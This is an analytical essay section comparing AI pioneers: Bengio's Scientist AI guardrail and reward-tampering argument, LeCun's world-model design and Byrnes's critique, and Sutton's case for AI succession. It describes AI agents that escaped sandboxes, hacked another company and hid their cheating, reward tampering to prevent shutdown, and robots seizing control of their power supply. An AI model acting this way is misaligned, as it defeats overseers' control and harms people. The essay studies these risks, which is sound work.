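Bengio's main technical work on safety is the February 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he, Cohen and colleagues argue that both main ways of training today's AI systems tend to produce aims that nobody intended.

One way is imitation. A language model learns to continue text written by all sorts of people, who have goals, protect themselves and sometimes lie. The wording of a request influences which sort of person the model imitates. Developers try to make it imitate someone benevolent, but they can't anticipate every request.

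The other way is reward, in which a developer scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may not capture what the developer wants. Even when it does, the system can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

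The paper's most worrying case is reward tampering. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly can just take the fish. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI system might work out that its rewards are numbers in a computer's memory and that it could set them itself. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since that would end the rewards. The paper cites a proof, by Cohen and two others, that under fairly mild assumptions the best way to maximise long-run reward is to tamper with it.

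But the proof concerns an ideal maximiser of reward, and training may not produce one. The agent in the video game didn't pursue reward but learned a crude habit that happened to earn it during training. That is still an unwanted aim, but a habit of running to the end of a level gives a system much less reason to resist shutdown than a desire for endless reward would. How much of Bengio's argument applies to real systems depends on which of these training tends to produce as systems become more capable, and we can't learn that from the proof.

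### Scientist AI

As an alternative, Bengio and his co-authors propose *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. They think dangerous agency combines intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

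It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight according to how probable the data make it. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y given X) = sum over all theories T of [weight of T × P(Y given X and T)]

Suppose an AI agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a weight of 95%, is that the update is routine and has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. Another, with a weight of 5%, is that the agent has hidden something in the update and the chance of serious harm is 40%. The inference machine returns 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. A system that used only the likelier theory would return 0.1%.

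As a guardrail, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, say 1%. Since "harm" is ambiguous, the guardrail would block an action if the estimate exceeded the threshold on any plausible reading of the safety rules. This also addresses Bengio's problem with G and S, because an agent gains nothing by finding a convenient reading of the rules if the guardrail checks the other readings too.

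The Scientist AI would be trained differently from a chatbot. A chatbot that has read "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. The Scientist AI would treat the truth of the sentence as a separate, hidden fact, and the sentence as weak evidence about it. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose answers for their effects. When a forecast could change the result, as in an election, the Scientist AI would predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

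Bengio and his co-authors raise a serious objection to their own proposal. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, doing it, and reporting what happened. The authors propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, but they concede that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

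Another objection is that the guarantees apply to perfect training, which nobody can achieve. Bengio and his co-authors reply that more computing power brings the system closer to the ideal, and that it can report how uncertain its estimates are. I doubt that this is enough for a guardrail. If an agent takes a million actions a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a threshold of 1% would let all of them through, and we should expect about 100 to cause harm. The threshold would have to be far lower, and the system would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. Bengio and his co-authors note that aviation keeps catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, and they admit that AI is still far from measuring risk so precisely.

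Timing is also a problem. Bengio and his co-authors say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it has to keep pace with the leading companies' models. Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing model, but that model would have been trained by the same methods whose results they distrust. Their long-term plan, to train a system from scratch, avoids this but will take longer. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a 2026 podcast interview, Rob Wiblin raises the criticism that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more, that developers could build it in stages, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest.

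### What the safety research has added

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop these ideas. Its work has made him more optimistic, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he says that a network trained only to understand the world can come with extremely strong probabilistic guarantees against doing bad things, and that two years earlier he would have called this impossible. The biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that companies want agents, but according to the podcast, Bengio now believes he can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the guarantees.

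These are theoretical advances, and the finished system doesn't exist yet. In the September 2026 *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio says he is confident that people can create AI that demonstrably stays under control, and says he is "working toward that goal". According to the October letter, Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. LawZero is also preparing to expand to Berlin, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

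I think Bengio is now an expert, by Croce's standard, on whether safety methods will work. He has proposed an original method, Scientist AI, analysed its weaknesses in print and extended it in response to criticism. Croce requires only the capacity to make progress, so Bengio could qualify even if Scientist AI fails.

His earlier work helped him here, a good example of *transfer*, in which competence on one set of questions carries over to another. The inference machine could use generative flow networks, a technique he helped introduce in 2021, which trains a network to produce candidates in proportion to their scores instead of only the highest-scoring one. A system that must consider several theories at once needs something like this. However, he can know how to design a new safety method without knowing how likely the existing ones are to fail, and someone with a rival proposal has a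 reason to think poorly of them.

The case is weaker on what aims training will give AI systems. The experiment with the coin was other people's work, and the proof about reward tampering predates the paper. Bengio has assembled this evidence and knows it thoroughly, which makes him an expert in Goldman's weak sense. His chairing of the International AI Safety Report is also good evidence of this. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, an article on the 2026 edition, he says that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. He says models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes being able to tell a test from real use.

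In the Security Council speech, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. He and his co-authors had warned about roughly this kind of behaviour, and that counts in their favour. But their most catastrophic scenarios depend on an agent having a lasting aim of preserving itself, and an agent can cheat to finish a task without having that aim.

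### A call to leave

In his open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio says he is more confident than ever that people will be able to keep AI under control. He also says the leading companies may be pushing humanity towards the brink. These claims are consistent if the main danger is that companies will build something uncontrollable before anyone finishes a safe alternative. In that case, his verdict depends heavily on how people and institutions will act, and neither his deep learning research nor Scientist AI is evidence about that.

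He addresses the letter to the researchers he trained and "the ones who trained on my work", and tells those who truly put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He grants that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of getting the next model out more easily. He rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, has to get there first, and quotes a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic on the fatalism among former colleagues.

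Safety staff who leave a company could make things worse if it would release the same model on the same day without them, but they could slow the release if the company needs them to make it possible. People inside the companies are better placed than Bengio to know which is true, though their salaries and friendships could bias them in the way he describes. He isn't neutral either, since he tells readers that LawZero needs people like them.

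On 24 November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduced him as the most cited scientist alive and credited him with foundational work on deep neural networks. People usually introduce him this way, but his work since 2023 is a better reason to listen to him about whether AI can be made safe.

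## Yann LeCun: the case that catastrophe can be engineered away

Yann LeCun has also published a design for AI systems that he thinks people could control. It appeared in June 2022, more than two years before Bengio's paper on Scientist AI, and Bengio commented on the draft. Both designs rely on a model of the world that predicts an action's consequences. But Bengio fears that a safe design will come too late, while LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, as they did with aircraft.

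### Why LeCun isn't worried

LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, he argued that intelligence doesn't generate a drive to dominate any more than horns do. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun described the idea of AI taking over as a projection of human nature onto machines. His argument has some merit. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades without pursuing any goal beyond the game, and many brilliant mathematicians try hard to avoid becoming head of their department.

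LeCun also thinks that language models, which learn to predict the next word, won't become intelligent enough to be a threat. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a *world model*, which predicts how the world will change after each possible action, so that the agent can compare actions before choosing one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn not to take a bend too fast. The teenager already knows roughly how heavy objects move, and can predict a skid without experiencing one.

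LeCun doubts that text can supply this knowledge, because people never write down much of what they know from living in the physical world. He also doubts that the method behind language models will work for video. A language model represents uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every word in its dictionary, which is practical for 100,000 words. But even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no computer could store a probability for each. LeCun proposes instead the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each stretch of video into a shorter description that omits unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and then predicts the next description instead of the next picture.

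LeCun's best-known argument is a comparison with jet engines. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so he thinks demanding to know how it will be safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. According to Taylor, he conceded that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected this to take many years. He argued that such a machine would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people realised a design was unsafe, they could choose not to build it. 박 reports that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he went further, saying that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

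Aviation does show what engineers can achieve through repeated attempts. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand it. But engineers can learn this way only if someone is left to investigate the crash and build a better version, and a permanent catastrophe would rule that out. The comparison therefore helps LeCun only if smaller failures come first and teach engineers what they need to know, so his case depends heavily on progress being gradual.

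### An agent with built-in guardrails

In his 2022 paper, LeCun proposes a design in which engineers choose an AI system's aims. He calls the work a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas come from other people. His contribution is a proposal for fitting them together.

His agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The actor proposes actions. The cost module gives each state a number that measures the agent's "discomfort", and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

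To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T], and the cost module adds up their costs:

total cost = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor revises the sequence of actions until it finds one with a low total cost. It carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again. Control engineers have used much the same method since the 1950s, but LeCun's agent would learn its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

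The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers hard-wire. It contains the agent's basic drives and can contain safety rules. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, lists breaking a hard-coded behavioural constraint as one source of discomfort. TC is the trainable cost, or *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent doesn't have to simulate every plan to its end. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour as it learns.

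Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of hot soup to a table while a child plays on the floor. Its intrinsic cost is 1 for every second until the soup arrives, plus 50 if the pan comes within a metre of the child. The direct route takes 5 seconds and passes within a metre of the child, so its total cost is 55. A detour takes 12 seconds and has a total cost of 12. The robot therefore takes the detour, without having to learn from an accident.

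This has an advantage over penalising a language model for bad answers and hoping the lesson generalises. The rule about the child applies to every plan the robot considers, including plans its designers never thought of, as long as the world model predicts where the child will be and the cost module recognises her. LeCun (2023) called this approach "Objective-Driven AI" in a talk. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a later discussion in which he said such systems could be safe by design, with a risk comparable to that of flying.

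However, the rule is not strictly "immutable", because the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum and the configurator can change the weights. If it reduced the weight on the child from 50 to 5, the direct route would have a cost of 10 and the robot would take it, even though every hard-wired term was still in place. LeCun suggests adjusting the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, because complex adjustments might make the agent's drives hard to control. That limit would still allow this change, since changing one weight is about as simple as an adjustment can be. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

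The agent also has a fast mode. Because planning is slow, the agent trains a separate network to imitate its plans, and this network chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. He was arguing for world models, but his own agent would run the same risk whenever it used its fast mode in an unfamiliar situation.

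### What to put in the cost module

The most detailed objection to LeCun's design came in May 2023 from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI systems good motivations. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI, and even to controllable AI, but argues that nobody knows what code to write in the intrinsic cost module. He thinks LeCun has moved the problem of *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend, into that module without solving it.

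LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include hunger, pain and curiosity. For a robot, hunger might be a cost for having a low battery. If the robot predicts that its owners may not recharge it, plans that give it control of its own power supply will have a low cost, whether it gets that control by flattering its owners or by bypassing them. This is instrumental convergence again, and it is a good reply to LeCun's point about horns, because a capable planner with no drive to dominate can still seek control to keep its battery charged.

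Byrnes argues that deleting these three drives wouldn't be enough. A system might not learn well without curiosity, and many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive.

LeCun also suggests kinder drives, such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. He describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. Byrnes imagines engineers paying people to watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on whether nearby humans are joyful, whether anyone is in pain, and whether someone is praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict these scores, and the engineers freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A robot could then do extremely well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, because they would be close by, happy and full of praise.

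Byrnes claims that some failure of this kind is likely, though not necessarily this particular one, because planning searches for the plans that score best and will therefore find the scoring network's mistakes. Suppose the network is badly wrong about one plan in a million and rates those plans as the best of all. A robot that picked a plan at random would almost never pick one of them, but a robot that compared ten million plans would come across about ten and choose one because it looked best. Freezing the scoring network prevents later learning from corrupting it but also preserves its mistakes. The critic has a similar weakness, since it has to estimate scores for futures unlike anything in its experience.

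LeCun has said on Twitter that alignment will be manageable and less difficult than many people claim, but that this is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. The lack of a design is a reasonable reply to anyone who is certain of disaster, but it is less helpful to someone with no concerns at all, because it also makes it too early to know that such a system would be safe.

A more constructive reply is *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum post that answers Byrnes point by point. It proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to track how much the kind and self-serving drives each contribute to a plan. Saving battery power is a normal reason for a robot to move its arm one way rather than another, but if a plan for the whole day depended unusually heavily on gaining resources, the controller would make the robot plan again. The post concedes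 that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and says that rival approaches aren't provably safe either. It also agrees with LeCun's critics that a robot might tamper with the supposedly immutable cost, and that nobody has solved this problem.

Byrnes grants that a solution is possible in principle, because something in most people's brains makes them care about others. He also thinks LeCun is better qualified than most to look for one. By Croce's standard, LeCun is an expert on how a machine could learn a model of the world. But his paper has only a few sentences on what his guardrails would contain, whereas Bengio and his co-authors examined at length how their guardrail could fail. LeCun's expertise on the world model doesn't extend to the cost module, even though both appear in the same diagram.

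### What LeCun said language models couldn't do

LeCun has made several dated claims about the limits of language models. In January 2022, he said that a model trained on text would not learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Any leading chatbot can now explain that the object moves with the table, and discuss whether a tall vase would topple. This test is imperfect because many of these models have also trained on images, and people have written about LeCun's example since he gave it. But the models also handle other objects and surfaces. LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can't learn what no text states outright, but millions of sentences about spilled drinks and removal vans contain the information indirectly.

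In the June 2022 paper, he wrote that current models could do only very limited reasoning, and that it was essentially impossible to give one a goal on the fly. Companies now sell agents that can be given a goal in one sentence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, confirmed the result the next day.

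Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the model extensively for months, and that the proof doesn't mean general intelligence has arrived. He is right about general intelligence, but a model capable of only very limited reasoning would not have helped Alpöge much.

LeCun could fairly say that he was writing about the models of 2022. Since then, companies have made them bigger and trained them extensively with reinforcement learning to solve problems. His slogan at the time was that scaling is not enough, and he may have been right. But he expected the missing piece to be a new architecture built around a world model, and the companies got much further than he expected without adopting his.

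His more recent claims are broader. In a January interview with the *New York Times*, cited by NYU Courant (2026), he warned that the industry was heading toward a "dead end". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, though he granted that they are superhuman at translation and some coding. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

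Those are large exceptions. Computers can check answers in both subjects, which makes it easier to train models on them. The exceptions may therefore not spread to subjects where checking is harder. But AI systems are themselves software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, language models could help produce a dangerous system even if they never learn physical chores such as washing dishes.

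Whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence is still untested, and LeCun's best evidence that they can't comes from robots. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (金融界, 2026) reports him saying in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. He says language models don't reliably grasp physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He may well be right that the next breakthrough will come from systems that act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). But he has also said that world models may take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025), so we may not find out until the mid-2030s.

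LeCun's mistakes about what language models would learn from text don't show that his own design would be unsafe. He could still be right that a planner with a well-chosen objective would behave well. But his guardrails only protect people from systems that have them, so his forecast about language models still matters. If the first dangerous systems are developed from today's chatbots, a safe design for a different kind of machine won't help.

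### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun told Forlini in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were leaky and horribly designed. He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. In Seoul he said again that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks.

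Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like LeCun, held OpenAI's management responsible, and that a safety researcher at OpenAI named poor cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun's account of the sandboxes helps explain the incident, since the attack could have happened without the agents wanting to be free, and a properly sealed sandbox would have stopped it. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, but these remarks don't help explain what happened.

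The strongest answer to LeCun uses his own description of the agents, that they were doing what people had asked. If so, hacking another company was a means to completing the task. Byrnes's robot likewise gets control of its power supply as a means to an end, without malice or any drive to dominate. The leak in the sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they used it, or why agents hid their cheating, as Bengio told the Security Council they had. A better sandbox would remove one opportunity, but the agents would still tend to look for others.

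Sandboxes are also mainly for testing. Customers want agents that can send emails, change code on live servers and spend money, which an agent can't do from inside a sealed environment. LeCun proposes constraining agents in the outside world with guardrails in their cost module, but today's agents are language models and don't have one. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that agents based on language models were "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026).

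This is hard to reconcile with "zero concerns" unless he expects the disasters to be small. That seems to be his view, since he also says current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Today's agents don't worry him because their abilities are limited, and future ones don't because of how he expects engineers to design them. Neither reason would apply to agents based on language models if they became capable enough to cause a catastrophe. So his reassurance about the near future depends mostly on his forecast of how capable language models can become, and his past forecasts about this have been poor.

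LeCun is now trying to build the alternative. He left Meta, where managers had drawn his research group into short-term work on the company's language models, and founded AMI Labs. Its goal, as quoted in Fortune (2025), is to build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan complex sequences of actions. Its world models use JEPA, and Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, says they are for industry. The company stands to benefit commercially if language models are a dead end, but in 2022, when he worked for a company that was building them, LeCun was already arguing that scaling them wasn't enough.

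AMI's first partner is Nabla, a health technology company that plans to use the world models in medical systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. That would be a useful test of LeCun's claim about engineering, because a regulator will want evidence that the guardrails work. But if world models need a decade to mature, his design has the same timing problem as Bengio's, because other companies are already selling the kind of agent that LeCun called a recipe for disaster.

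## Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: when the dispute is about what counts as a catastrophe

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all want people to stay in control of AI, but they disagree about how likely that is. Richard Sutton expects people to lose control eventually and thinks we should welcome it. His credentials are as good as theirs. He and Andrew Barto, who supervised his doctorate, won the 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025).

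Reinforcement learning is the training by reward that worries Bengio. An AI system tries things and gets a score, so nobody has to show it the right action. The difficulty is that reward often arrives late. A chess program finds out that it has won only at the end of the game, and by then it has made perhaps 40 moves, some of them bad. Barto and Sutton's foremost contribution, temporal difference learning, has the program estimate how well each position will turn out, and correct that estimate as soon as it sees the next position:

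new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.60, then at 0.70 one move later. With no reward yet and a step size of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.61, so it learns from the move before the game ends.

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their most capable models. In Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Matt Riemer, an engineer at IBM, calls it the most prominent way of training models to reason. It suits mathematics well because answers are either right or wrong, which makes the reward easy to define. Reinforcement learning is also the source of many worries about unwanted aims. The video game agent that ignored the coin learned from reward, and so would the system that Bengio fears will tamper with its own reward.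 So Barto and Sutton won their prize for work on how machines come to pursue goals, which is closer to the alleged danger than the work that the 2018 laureates won for.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton laid out his argument for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. It begins with four predictions:

1. No government or organisation will give humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
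2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level AI, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

These are all empirical claims, which events could prove wrong. Sutton concludes from them that power will inevitably pass to AI systems or to people augmented with AI. The lack of a world authority matters because such an authority might be able to stop the research.

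Patel accepted all four. Sutton is fairly cautious about when we will understand intelligence in depth. He gives a 10% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040, 金 (2026) reports in *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. According to 凤凰网, he thinks today's AI is weak and unreliable, though very useful. Like LeCun, he believes language models are missing something essential. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts.

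The prediction about power is the most doubtful. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and the physicists who designed the atomic bomb didn't get to decide how governments used it. But the gap between a superintelligent system and a person could be far larger than the gap between two people, and humans do dominate every other species. At a conference in Toronto in 2023, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones (Rifat, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). The dodo died out within about a century of sailors reaching Mauritius, though, which suggests that smarter beings can wipe out a species without intending to.

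None of the four predictions implies that succession would be good. For that, Sutton relies on judgments of value:

- Understanding intelligence well enough to design it would be a great achievement, and people should be proud of it.
- Humans are not entitled to have things their way just because they were here first.
- What matters about humanity can continue without biological humans.

He supports the first of these by dividing the history of the universe into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. Now life is giving rise to designed beings that can design others. He also told Patel that he thinks the world is currently "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes it as it is.

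Sutton has held roughly this view for over a decade. In a 2015 talk, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk at UCLA, he still calls AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and recommends embracing it with courage and pride.

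He doesn't predict extinction, however. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded. He said he didn't think that was true at all, and that the world would become more interesting for people. That is compatible with succession, since people can lead interesting lives without being in charge. But he also told Jacobin that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness can go on without "meat humans".

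Others in the industry share this attitude. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes an essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Price had divided AI researchers into optimists who thought they could align AI and pessimists who thought it might kill everyone, and he was surprised to meet people who didn't see human extinction as a problem.

### Would it be so bad?

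Even if succession is inevitable, it might still be terrible. Everyone alive today will die eventually, but we still build hospitals and punish murderers. Delaying succession by a century would also matter a great deal to the people who lived during that time. And if nothing we do can affect succession, there is little point in urging people not to resist it.

Sutton's best answer is that resisting the handover could make it worse. In Toronto he warned that AI agents confined to an inferior status might eventually assert their place as our successors. He also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, though he didn't extend this to systems such as self-driving cars. If powerful AI systems turn out to have feelings, this is a serious moral point. But someone who thinks it would be wrong to control a superintelligent being and dangerous to leave it uncontrolled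 has a good reason not to build one yet.

Patel objected that change can be good or bad. He said a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him. Sutton had suggested that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate the systems' achievements. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He compared developers to parents, who don't plan their children's careers but try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

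The objection from consent is harder for Sutton to answer. A man who kills a family, moves into their house, and raises happy and talented children there has still wronged the people he killed. In the same way, AI systems that took over by killing or subjugating people would have done something terrible even if they then built a magnificent civilisation. Adding up the intelligence or happiness that exists afterwards leaves out this wrong.

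Sutton accepts at least part of this. Near the end of the interview he said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important. That is hard to reconcile with his relaxed question in 2015 about AI killing everyone, but he may have changed his mind, and the later statement is more reasonable.

This conflicts with his first prediction. If people will never agree on how to run the world, some of them will refuse to hand it over, and succession will be imposed on them. Letting each person choose whether to merge with machines or carry on as before wouldn't solve this, because those who carried on would still live in a world that somebody else controlled. Sutton is right that most people already have no influence over nation states or atom bombs, but they would still have a strong complaint if someone dropped a bomb on them.

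Sutton also thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and he prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation to central control. His worry about central control is reasonable when applied to governments, but it applies to AI laboratories too, because a small team that builds a superintelligent system makes a decision about the future on behalf of everyone else.

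The objection from consent mostly disappears if nobody uses force and humanity dwindles away in comfort. The remaining disagreement is about what is valuable. Someone who cares about knowledge and experience wherever they occur might be content with this future, but someone who cares about human beings in particular, or about the continuation of their own culture and family, would think it a disaster.

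Even the first person would need to know whether the successors were conscious. If they weren't, the universe could fill up with brilliant machines and contain nobody who enjoyed any of it. Sutton's research on reward doesn't answer this question, even though reward sounds like pleasure. ACM defines reward as a signal related to the quality of an agent's behaviour, and in the chess program it is just a number in a formula. Someone could know everything about how that number changes a system's behaviour and still not know whether the system feels anything.

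### Barto's bridge

Barto's public comments at the time of the award were about present-day products. Speaking to the *Financial Times*, as quoted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, he compared the way companies develop AI to "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it". He said releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice.

LeCun's comparison with jet engines depends on engineers doing for AI what they did for aircraft. Barto complains that the companies aren't doing this. He is retired and doesn't see how they test their models internally, so he may underestimate how much testing they do before a release, but evidence about that testing could settle whether he is right.

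His other warnings are closer to his research. In Michigan Engineering's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing*, he says that reinforcement learning systems can learn to do things nobody expected, some of them harmful. He told Brodsky that this is why designers need to specify rewards carefully. Asked about alignment, he called it "a non-trivial problem" and said he had no prescription for it. Barto helped invent the method, so his testimony about what aims training will produce is useful. It doesn't show that those aims would lead to a catastrophe, and we shouldn't count him as another laureate warning about extinction.

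Barto also told Brodsky that he doesn't see the use of making human-level intelligence a goal. Sutton, by contrast, has just founded a company to pursue what he calls true intelligence. The two developed the same ideas and wrote the field's standard textbook together, so it would be odd to attribute this difference to one of them understanding reinforcement learning better.

### Who could be an expert on this?

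Hinton and Sutton both think AI may well end up more powerful than people, but Hinton calls this a danger to humanity, while Sutton calls it a reason for pride. A permanent loss of human control counts as an AI catastrophe only if it is about as bad as extinction, so a person has to decide how bad it is before estimating the probability of catastrophe. Two builders with identical forecasts could therefore report very different probabilities. Sutton also does not share LeCun's view that people will stay in control. He has said that fear of AI is exaggerated and that some who benefit from the fear stoke it (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes the speech), but in the same speech he predicted that power would flow to the most intelligent agents.

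Moral philosophers are the most plausible experts on whether succession would be bad, a question on which the mathematics of reward has no bearing. They know the arguments about extinction, consent and the value of future lives, and they are practised at spotting where an argument slips from "this will happen" to "this is good". They can also test a principle on other cases. If it is fine for more capable minds to replace less capable ones, it seems fine for a cleverer nation to replace a less clever one, and almost nobody accepts that. Their knowledge and skill make them experts in Goldman's weak sense.

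Philosophers disagree about these questions as sharply as the laureates do about AI, so there is a case that nobody is an expert in the strong sense. Croce requires an expert to be able to give true answers to disputed questions. A chemist can check an answer by running an experiment, but a philosopher can check a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which an opponent may not share. So we have no independent way to find out which philosophers are good at answering moral questions. They could be like Grundmann's phrenologist, who knew more than anyone else about a subject in which nobody was competent.

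That comparison is probably too harsh. Defenders of slavery made mistakes about the facts and about what followed from their own principles, and their critics pointed these out at the time. So some people do reason better about morality than others. But doing so doesn't require a philosophy degree. Patel, a podcaster, made several of the best objections to Sutton's argument.

Expertise also doesn't give someone the right to decide for others. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about what an operation will do, but she still needs the patient's permission, because the patient has to live with the result. Even a perfect moral expert who was sure that succession would be wonderful would need something similar from the people it would displace. Sutton might agree, given what he says about voluntary change. In Sutton and Linke's *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with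 Cam Linke* (2025), he also says that "there are no authorities in science", and it would be strange to treat him as an authority on ethics.

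## The people who build today's leading systems

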